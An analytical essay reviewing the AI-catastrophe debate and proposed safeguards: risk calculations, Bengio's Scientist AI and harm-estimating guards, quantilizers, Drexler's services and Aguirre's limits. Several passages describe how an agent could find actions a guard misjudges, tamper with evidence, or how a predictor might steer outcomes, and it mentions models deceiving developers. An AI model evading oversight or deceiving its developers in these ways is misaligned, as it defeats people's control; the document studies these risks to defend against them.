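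Researchers who have studied the argument about AI for years, including Christiano, still dispute several of its steps, whereas anyone who follows the argument about 139 accepts it because it has no step to dispute.

In his response to another review of the book, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, addressed the charge of overconfidence. He said the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. Harms thought it would be a mistake for a non-expert to become as pessimistic as they are from reading one short introductory book.

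This is a reasonable account of how two people came to be so sure. It also supports much of what the critics say, because readers can't inspect those years of failed attempts and must judge by the published arguments.

### Four ways to survive

If the arguments don't establish near-certainty, somebody still has to say how large the risk is. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach this by asking how humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years. They describe four main ways:

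- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans it.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It happens only if all four ways of avoiding it fail. Its probability is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. They calculate this probability for several imaginary people, who disagree about how likely each way is to succeed once the earlier ones have failed.

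| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Risk of destruction** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think only the strong optimist is unreasonable. They argue that each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. Oversight, for example, depends on people and switches that sometimes fail, and small risks add up over thousands of years. They conclude that the risk of destruction is probably at least 5%. If barriers and bans together have at most an 80% chance of stopping powerful AI, keeping the risk under 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work.

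One objection to the third way is that companies will train AI workers to favour some people over others, which will bring the AI into conflict with humans. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replied that this is no good reason to have less confidence in the third way. Svarc pointed out that nation-states also favour some people over others and sometimes fight, and that this alone doesn't show that a very powerful state would destroy humanity.

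They had also argued that power helps with almost any goal. Svarc answered that a father wants some money and influence so that he can look after his children, but it doesn't follow that getting more is always in his interest. The conclusion that AI would destroy humanity requires a much stronger premise, that for a wide range of goals an AI would do best overall by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity. Svarc found no defence of that premise in their paper. He also criticised their evidence that current training methods are inadequate, because half of the failures they cited to show the weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback were older than the technique.

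In a published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne said that they had never meant to prove that alignment will fail, and that each of their objections only had to lower its chance of success by a few percentage points. They also doubted the comparison with nation-states, which keep the peace partly by deterring one another, because humans may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They cited newer experiments in which leading models had deceived their developers.

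Svarc is right that conflict doesn't entail destruction, and that the original paper left a gap between them. But a drop of a few percentage points can greatly raise the risk estimate of someone who starts out confident. Lowering the estimated chance that alignment works from 90% to 80%, with the other figures unchanged, doubles the total risk. Svarc's reply shows that nobody has to make that change because of the four arguments, but not that 90% was a sensible figure to begin with.

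The calculation can also understate the risk. If alignment fails because the problem is harder than people expected, oversight will probably be harder too. If the moderate optimist therefore cuts the chance that oversight works from 50% to 20%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 10%.

Harms raises a more general objection to this kind of calculation in his reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control. Harms says people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist gets a risk of 6.25% from four stages at 50%, but would get 1.6% from six. Harms shows that the same method can also make disaster look likely, since giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next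 hundred years implies a 63% chance that it will not survive all of them.

Leonard Dung suspected an error in the other direction. He argued in his own reply to the philosophers that humanity could survive in other ways, such as in a world with many superhuman systems where the aligned ones restrain the rest. The result of the four-part calculation would then be only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that they had missed much. The 5% figure remains a reasonable judgement, but nobody has derived it from anything firmer.

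### Many partial measures

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, and gives 1% to 40% as an illustration. He argues that people with estimates in this range should pursue many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Each would help a little, and many would be fairly easy.

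MacAskill fears that the message of near-certain doom will draw people away from these measures. Some may accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development in so few hands that a small group of humans could seize power. Others may decide that a worldwide ban will never happen and give up. He describes trying to interest a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because the donor thought AI safety meant stopping AI development, and considered that a stupid idea.

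A high estimate of the risk doesn't by itself make partial measures worthless. Suppose ten measures each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they would cut a 20% risk to about 7% and a 95% risk to about 33%, so the pessimist gains far more from them than the optimist. Yudkowsky and Soares have little hope in such measures because they expect a common cause to defeat most of them together, which is a separate claim from their estimate of the risk.

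Partial measures can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. They want people to prepare to use any accident to build support for a ban, though they don't suggest letting cities be destroyed.

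Harms says criticism like MacAskill's misdescribes MIRI, where Harms himself does alignment research every day. That answers the charge that MIRI considers everything except a ban futile. It doesn't resolve MacAskill's worry about how the public and donors will hear the message, which would apply even if the message were true.

### How low the risk would have to be

Even if catastrophe is not nearly certain, its probability could still fall anywhere in a very wide range. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments as compatible with any chance of a takeover between 10% and 90%. Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is 2.6%, still calls the situation "very dire", and Kraus writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

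How low the risk must be to justify building now depends on how much of the benefit waiting would lose. An aligned superintelligence again scores 1 and a catastrophe 0. If waiting would lose a tenth of the benefit, it can score at most 0.9, so building now is better whenever the risk is below 10%. If waiting would lose only a hundredth of the benefit, the limit falls to 1%, and even a 2.6% risk could be too high if waiting removed enough of the danger.

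The comparison with children and the complaint about proof can't bring the risk below either limit, because they remove reasons to be nearly certain of disaster but give no reason to expect safety. MacAskill's criticism is about strategy, and it depends on a lower estimate of the risk that other arguments would have to support.

The good behaviour of today's systems is not strong evidence about much more capable ones, because a system too weak to take over would have reason to behave well whatever its goals were. This limits Barnett and colleagues' argument. The handover argument describes a process that might make the risk small, but to strengthen it, somebody would have to show that the first agents able to do a year of alignment research will follow their instructions even where nobody can check the work.

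## Systems that explain and predict but do not act

Most arguments for expecting disaster assume a system that pursues a goal, so one response is to build powerful non-agentic AI, which explains or predicts but has no goals of its own to pursue by acting. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether such a system could compete with agents and whether it would stay non-agentic.

### Tools and agents

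In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, later renamed MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reposted for discussion in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it has no "utility" it seeks to maximise. It shows a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not addressed the point about tools clearly in writing.

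Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* treated the proposal as a planning oracle, a system that answers questions about what to do, and argued that it would have safety problems of its own. A commenter in the wider debate gave the example of a medical AI that only prints reports, but chooses them for their effect on the patient. If it searches for the report that will most reliably get rid of a disease, it might find one so frightening that the patient kills himself, which would also get rid of the disease.

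Another commenter answered that a real tool would work out the answer first and decide separately how to present it, so no part of it would search for the most effective wording. Critics of Yudkowsky's reply also pointed out that even if some powerful tools are secretly agents, not all of them have to be.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a different route to agency. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone involved, so the best plan may well be to let the AI pursue the goal.

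In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen adds that agents will outcompete tools even if the tools work. Branwen argues that every problem is a reinforcement-learning problem, one of learning from trial and reward which actions work best. Even a predictor has to select which data to learn from and how much computation to use on a question, and a system that learns to make those choices itself should improve faster. Customers would also pay more for an AI that doesn't wait for a person to approve each step.

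One reply to Branwen is that agents are useful, but most of the intelligence comes from training large models to predict fixed data. Language models give this some support, because they acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text, before developers add training with rewards. This shows that prediction can produce a great deal of intelligence, but customers may still prefer agents. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that companies are making AI more agentic because their users want it. They also expect training for effectiveness to make AI more driven, whether or not anyone wants that.

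### How Scientist AI works

Yoshua Bengio's group has developed the idea of a non-agentic system furthest. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their design Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it.

The first part of the system is a world model, which generates theories about what causes what. Each theory gets a weight based on how well it fits the data and how short its description is. In the usual version of this rule, each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival must make the data about a thousand times more probable to end up with the same weight.

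The second part, an inference machine, answers questions. It estimates the probability of Y given X by averaging the answers of all the theories according to their weights. There are too many theories to list, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly by training on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the answers to become steadily more accurate with more computing power, even without more data.

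The averaging also makes the system more cautious. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that a new drug is poisonous. An ordinarily trained network may learn either theory, and if it learned the other one, it would classify the drug as safe. Scientist AI would report a substantial risk because it averages the predictions of both theories.

The system learns partly from human writing, but it isn't supposed to adopt the writers' opinions. If it finds the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it records only that somebody wrote it. Whether the sentence is true and what motivated the writer are both hidden causes that might explain why they wrote it. The system can then estimate the probability that the claim is true, which is different from predicting what a person would say about it.

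Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways to act on the world). A fully conscious person who cannot move has intelligence but no affordances. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but has no goals and very few affordances, since it can only give probabilities. For any question, the theories and data determine one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for the effects it would have. Scientist AI also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a goal over time.

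A goal here means a preference for one outcome over another. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and learns only to match the data, has no such preference. It would acquire one if its makers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero on 3 June 2025 to develop this design, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero would start from open-source models, demonstrate the method, and then ask governments, donors or AI companies to fund a version as large as the leading systems. Bengio said that by January 2026 he was convinced people could build AI without hidden goals, though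 three years earlier he had been desperate about the risks (Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026)).

LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical safety case from July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues). The paper calls a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in what its predictions bring about. To produce one, developers must never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Even when choosing between saved versions of the network, they may look only at the fixed training data. If they later see what a forecast led to, they can add that observation to the data for a new training run, as they would any other fact.

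Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and the paper's central theorem limits the chance of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would cause too much harm even with a guard checking them. If all possible predictors are grouped by their training score, R is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that fraction by happening to favour the dangerous predictors within a group. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

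Those figures are invented, and the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that are consistent with one another, which a randomly chosen predictor would almost never give. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for its effects on the world.

A sceptic would probably attack C. Training favours predictors that reason well. If good reasoning tends to come with goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, training could favour dangerous predictors even if no one rewards them for being dangerous. The theorem can't settle this because it assumes a limit on C.

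The safety case also leaves out harm from a single honest mistake, deliberate misuse, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. It measures danger by the best estimate the data allows, so it gives no protection from a hazard that the data doesn't reveal. It lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into statements such as "this person claimed X", but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero has defended a design, and engineers can't yet test whether a large system built this way would meet the theorem's conditions.

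### A guard on other systems

Bengio expects companies to build agents despite the risk, so he also wants to use a non-agentic system to check the agents' actions. When an agent proposes an action, this system estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a set limit.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate the problem by imagining a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes on whether an action is safe, the majority may overrule that member. The committee never underestimates the danger if it goes by whoever predicts the most harm.

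In practice some theories are more plausible than others. Suppose a guard has three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average is about 0.054, so a guard that uses the average with a limit of 0.1 permits the action. A guard that relies on the most cautious plausible theory uses C's estimate of 0.5 and forbids it.

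The result depends on which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and choose a fraction α. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Theory C has a tenth of the total weight, so it is plausible if α is 0.1 or less. If α is 0.2, C is not plausible. The highest remaining estimate is then 0.01, so even the cautious guard permits the action.

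They prove that if α is small enough, the true theory will very probably remain plausible however much data arrives, in which case the guard will never underestimate the risk. But α may have to be extremely small. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million, and the developers want to be 95% sure of keeping it. α must then be below 0.05 times one in a million, or one in 20 million. A guard that considers such unlikely theories may find one that predicts disaster from almost any action.

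The paper's experiment had a similar result. In a simple game, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options and learned about their payoffs as it played, but any payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the guard blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and the agent earned little. With a large α, explosions were common. At intermediate values, the cautious guard did about as well as one that used the average.

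The experiment also included an idealized guard that had access to the true theory. With a limit of 0.1, even this guard let the agent blow itself up in many games. A game could last 25 turns, and 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. If an agent takes thousands of actions, even a limit that seems strict for one action can allow a high total risk.

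### How the four objections apply

The objection about the first critical try is weaker against a predictor that only answers questions. If the predictor has no goals, its errors are ordinary ones that people can usually correct. But the objection applies fully when people use the predictor to guard an agent that could take over, because they could not have safely tested the guard on such an agent beforehand. Bengio and colleagues also hope that Scientist AI will help people build superintelligence more safely, but anyone who built superintelligence with its advice would still get only one try.

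Scientist AI is mainly meant to get around the objection about goals. Its developers don't have to give it the right goal, but they must avoid giving it any goal by accident, and training still shows them only its outputs. A network with a hidden goal could predict honestly for as long as doing so served that goal.

Bengio and colleagues have a good reply for a perfectly trained system, which would be harmless whatever went on inside it because it would give the one correct answer to every question. For real networks, which are never perfect, they argue that dangerous predictors are rare. That argument is fairly strong if a takeover would need hundreds of coordinated lies, but much weaker if three or four would be enough.

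The objection about measurable stand-ins mostly does not apply to the predictor itself. A chatbot trained on people's approval can learn to flatter them, because approval is only a stand-in for a good answer. Scientist AI's target is the weighted average of the theories itself, so optimising harder should bring it closer. But the guard's estimate of harm is also a stand-in. An agent that searches hard for actions the guard will allow may find ones the guard wrongly rates as safe, and the 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.

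The cautious guard partly protects against an agent that tampers with the evidence. In ARC's vault example, suppose one theory defines harm as losing the diamond and another defines it as the camera showing that the diamond is gone. As long as the camera works, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data can't show which is right. An averaging guard might put most of its weight on the camera theory, but a cautious guard with a small enough α keeps both theories and blocks the first plan to tamper with the camera, because the diamond theory predicts harm.

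Bengio responds to the objection about weak overseers by proposing a stronger one. He told The Guardian, as TRT World reported, that the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. People would then have to decide whether to trust the guard, whose judgements they couldn't fully check either. They could ask it to justify any step of its reasoning in more detail, but beyond that they would be relying on the argument about how its developers trained it. This is still an improvement if the guard has no reason to deceive them.

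### Predictions that change what they predict

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly contained AI can affect the world through its answers. Suppose savers trust an AI's forecasts about their bank. If it forecasts a 99% chance of collapse, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 99%. If it forecasts 20%, the chance is 20%. Either forecast would be accurate. But if the developers rewarded the AI for accuracy after the event, it would score better on average by forecasting 99%, because the outcome would be nearly certain. The AI would then have a reason to cause the collapse.

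Disinterested training removes that reason, since the predictor never gains from the effects of its forecasts. But somebody still has to choose between the two forecasts. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen in a world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This stops the AI from steering events, but the resulting forecast may be wrong as soon as savers read it.

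In the 2026 paper, the predictor estimates what each possible announcement would cause, and ordinary code then chooses which one to release, using rules that people can inspect. This is a better answer, but whoever writes the rules may be deciding whether the bank survives.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* also proposes letting an AI choose only from a short list of answers that people have reason to think are safe. Scientist AI could nearly meet this restriction if it gave only a single probability, but not if it wrote the explanations that would make it useful to researchers.

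### Users who build an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent. They would ask it what a person pursuing some goal would do next, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could run this loop without human involvement, and the loop would pursue a goal even though the predictor has none.

Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers, and withhold anything too likely to cause harm. This might work while LawZero or some other careful organisation runs the system, but a thief who copied it could leave out the check. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures can't solve the problem alone, and also call for security, laws and international treaties. The 2026 safety case likewise says that its guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in an agent.

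So even a complete success for Scientist AI would leave much of Nielsen's worry about safe systems in unsafe hands.

### Whether "true" means true

Scientist AI is useful only if its probability for "X is true" is an estimate of whether X is true. The network might instead learn to estimate whether well-informed people would say X, which would usually give the same answer. The reporters in ARC's builder-and-breaker game failed because of this problem.

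Bengio and colleagues' main answer is that the system must consider the truth of X as one possible cause whenever it explains why someone claimed X. The truth is often the simplest explanation for why many unconnected sources agree. For example, if a thousand ships' logs record similar tides, the simplest explanation is that the tides were similar. The data would also include direct measurements and checked mathematical proofs, which help define what "true" means.

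This works best where measurements are plentiful. When a thousand people repeat a myth, copying explains their agreement at least as well as the myth being true, so the system needs other evidence to choose between the two explanations. A guard would face some of the hardest cases, because nobody has measured whether an unprecedented action by a superintelligent agent leads to disaster. Bengio and colleagues present their assumptions about these less measurable subjects as premises for researchers to test. They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require fully solving this problem, because a network using such beliefs to cause harm would still have to give many misleading answers that are consistent with one another.

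### Competition from agents

Bengio argues that people can enjoy AI's benefits without agents. His best example is research, where a scientist could ask Scientist AI which experiment would best distinguish two theories, and then run that experiment. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them, so the system could be inventive as well as accurate. A non-agentic system may be nearly as useful as an agent for this kind of work.

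Many companies want an AI that does an employee's job without constant supervision, rather than one that only explains and predicts. Bengio acknowledged, Infobae reported, that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. Disinterested training also rules out the common commercial practice of keeping whichever version of a model customers like best, because that selects the model for the effects of its answers.

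Bengio and colleagues argue that only global coordination can end the race to build agents, and that governments would find it easier to agree on limits if people could get many of the benefits more safely. They don't claim that their design would win in an open market. In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio called for companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. His own plan gives him a practical reason to want this, because the guard has to be at least as capable as the agents it watches, and LawZero is trying to catch up with companies that have far more money and computing power.

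## Systems limited in scope or strength

Scientist AI is meant to be safe because it has no goals. Other researchers would build bounded systems, which can act but are limited in how hard they search for good actions, what work they do, or how they reason. Weak bounded systems easily avoid the universal objections, so the approach should be judged by whether systems strong enough to be worth building avoid them too.

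### Choosing at random among good actions

A system that always takes the highest-scoring action will take a disastrous one if its makers forgot to include the damage in the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A smaller goal doesn't solve this, because an AI whose goal is to make only a trillion paperclips may still get rid of anyone who might interrupt it.

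*New paper* summarises a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a trusted person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a system that takes the best action it can find.

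Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do:

1. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The expected cost of imitating the person is C, the sum of γ(a) × c(a) over all actions.
2. The quantilizer drops everything outside the best fraction q. The remaining probabilities add up to q, so it divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was before.
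3. If no action is more than 1/q times as likely, the expected cost is at most C/q.

If the trusted person would cause a catastrophe with one action in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 100 times as high, or one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if every catastrophic action is among the best-scoring 1%. This could happen, because seizing resources helps with many goals.

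The proof holds even though nobody knows which actions are catastrophic. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why more obvious methods can't give the same guarantee. A system that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then takes the highest-scoring one still settles on a single action. If that action has a hidden harm, there is no limit on the loss.

### Where the guarantee runs out

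The guarantee is useful only if catastrophic actions are rare enough in the base distribution. If 1% of the actions drawn from it are catastrophic and q is 0.01, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is 1, which rules out nothing. The catastrophic actions could make up the entire top 1%, and the quantilizer would then choose one every time. People rarely cause catastrophes when they book flights, but nobody knows how often they would if they were drawing up plans to design a superintelligence.

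This also limits how much a quantilizer can achieve. Suppose the trusted person would come up with a good enough plan with probability f. To find such a plan reliably, the quantilizer needs a q no larger than about f, so the bound on its risk is about C/f. If people would solve a problem in one attempt in a hundred and cause a catastrophe in one in a million, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. But if only one human plan in a billion would solve it, C/f is 1,000, and the proof gives no protection. A quantilizer is therefore safe for tasks that trusted people would complete by luck far more often than they would cause a catastrophe.

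Using a limited system repeatedly adds to the danger. If each of 10,000 actions carries a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, there is a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI buys or sells a single share every minute, while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. The right sequence of ordinary trades would start a dangerous AI.

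*When to use quantilization* concludes that the guarantee fails for a fully general, autonomous system, whose ordinary actions could have enormous good or bad effects far into the future. In that case, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. The essay leaves open whether quantilizers could do a narrower job that would make the world much safer.

Developers would also need a source for the base distribution, most likely a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related method that companies already use on language models. Developers train the model to earn rewards, but penalise it for departing too far from an imitation of human behaviour.

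An ideal imitator keeps every theory that fits its data. One theory might be that a person always acts carefully, and another that she acts carefully until some particular new event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If the second theory takes 20 more bits to describe, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent allowed to depart moderately from the imitator can wait for the event and then act on the second theory, even if no human ever would. A quantilizer built on the same imitator would start with the same fault. The one-in-a-million expected harm under its base distribution could come entirely from the imitator's uncertainty about how a person would act.

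More data helps extremely slowly, because simple but unprecedented events keep happening. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model in this way, it exploited the imitator's failure to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical way to test one.

Very small values of q may not be useful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider scores that are usually about right but occasionally far too high. If the errors are extreme enough, nearly all the highest-scoring actions have their scores by mistake, and a random choice among them is no better on average than a random choice from the base distribution. The two scoring models they examined mostly showed no sign of such errors, though they warn that future models might.

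Nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer. For a moderate q, a developer could draw thousands of actions, rank them and pick from the top fraction q, but for a q of one in a billion this would take far too long. In a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a co-author of a related proposal called training quantilizers an open problem.

### Many services instead of one agent

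In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes limiting the scope of each system. He argues that a large collection of specialised systems, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, could do everything people would want from a general agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would only turn one text into another and then stop. Training it to translate better with less computation would concentrate its computation on translating, because using any for other purposes would be wasteful. So a system can know a great deal about the world without having plans for it.

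Research on AI would be divided in the same way. One service might work out what a customer wants, another suggest designs, a third test them and a fourth monitor the finished product. AI could then improve AI very quickly without any system rewriting itself. Developers could test each product thoroughly because it would not change in use. Some products would be agents, but only for particular tasks. Drexler concludes that an agent with an open-ended ability to transform itself would add danger and hardly any value.

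Drexler's forecast about value has held up less well than his account of how services could work. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. He has since accepted that language models may make general agents easier to build than he thought, and that developers will probably build them. Anyone who wants to give an AI money and have it make more would also want such an agent.

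The universal objections hardly apply to a translation service, since people can correct its mistakes, but they do apply to the collection of services as a whole. If services design new services faster than people can check them, weak overseers are again in charge of a stronger system, even though each service is bounded. Drexler accepts that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that how to stop a group of services from behaving like an agent needs further study. He also thinks AI security services could constrain later agents, even superintelligent ones. Those services would have to work the first time such an agent seriously tried to get past them, so this part of his plan includes a first critical try.

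### Three properties that should not meet

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes restricting AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). According to his website for the essay, such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

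This restriction still permits many kinds of AI. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but it does only that and takes no action. A driverless car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot that waits for questions may be both general and clever. Aguirre wants people to get the benefits of AI from tools like these, and would enforce the restriction partly with compute ceilings, which are legal limits on the computation used to train or run a system.

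Autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add, because a short program can turn a general question-answering model, including Scientist AI, into an agent. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* quotes Aguirre as saying in an interview that AI systems largely "sit there until you ask them to do something", and reports his warning that companies are working towards systems that combine all three properties. In 2026, however, Sanders and Casar defended their bill by arguing that AI models could already hack into computers and automate research into smarter AI.

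The leading products are already general and highly competent at much of what they do. They fall outside the combination Aguirre would forbid mainly because of whatever limits remain on their autonomy.

Aguirre's test therefore identifies the systems to which the universal objections apply most strongly and stops people from building them, but it does not remove the objections. His condition for lifting the restriction is a "guarantee" of security, which is more than Yudkowsky asks for. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever give one, the restriction would be permanent in practice.

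### Reasoning that people can follow

Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company, wanted to limit how an AI thinks. Its paper *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", which the company considered a far simpler problem and a useful step towards solving alignment. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* explains that such a system would reason as people do, and would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its makers could then follow its reasoning and predict its capabilities.

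Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because it thought other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible. This made the proposal hard to judge. One reader of Conjecture's post complained that the proposal had no connection to other safety research and would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another welcomed it for being different, saying that nobody knew how to do alignment anyway.

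Conjecture's plan for Cognitive Emulation later became more like ordinary software engineering. The company described it as a way to automate business workflows by training language models for specific, predictable tasks, building systems from components, and using language models sparingly. In December 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the company's website, Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software". This is much closer to Drexler's services than to a machine that thinks like a person. It may well produce more reliable software, but it doesn't show that anyone can make a very powerful system reason in a human way.

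Even if an AI system could be fully restricted to reasoning that people can follow, two difficulties would remain. The best chess programs beat people partly by searching far more positions than anyone could follow, so a program restricted to human reasons for its moves would probably lose to them. An AI company that accepted the same restriction would risk losing to its competitors. If the system compensated with speed, doing a year of human thinking in an hour, people could follow any one step but could not read them all. They would have to trust other AI systems to check the rest.

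Human reasoning doesn't guarantee good intentions either. Most people might fail the god emperor test, and a faithful imitation of one of them would probably fail it too.

### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that it isn't enough for a careful developer to build a weak, safe system, because somebody else will later build a stronger one. The developer's system has to do something big enough to stop everyone else from doing so, and he thinks any system able to do that would be dangerous. A July 2025 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast with Aguirre raised the similar question of whether a superintelligence could be autonomous enough to do things that matter and still be controllable.

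This dilemma applies to all three limits. A quantilizer loses its guarantee when it needs a plan that people would almost never think of. Drexler's services are easy to check one at a time, but they might be able to stop a dangerous agent only by working together in ways nobody can check. A system that reasons as people do becomes hard to supervise when it is fast enough to outcompete other systems.

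Drexler suggests that protection could come from many AI services making thousands of modest improvements, such as software with fewer security holes and faster detection of new diseases, rather than from the single decisive act by one system that Yudkowsky imagines. No single service would have to be very powerful. This would make a takeover harder, but nobody knows whether it would be enough against a superintelligence that could look for whatever the services had missed.

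The other reply is that most people want AI to cure diseases, not to stop other AI, and AlphaFold has helped biologists a great deal without being general or autonomous. More intelligence would not remove every delay in medicine, because testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over several years takes at least that long. Some research may need a system that can plan and run long projects by itself, but a lot of research doesn't.

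I think people who propose building only limited systems concede half of Yudkowsky's argument, since a tool that finds new drugs won't prevent a reckless company from building a superintelligence.

Something other than bounded systems would have to deal with the danger from unbounded ones, and the obvious candidate is a law. Aguirre's proposal combines tools, which would provide the benefits, with a prohibition on unbounded systems. Without the prohibition, bounded systems would have to compete with unbounded ones.

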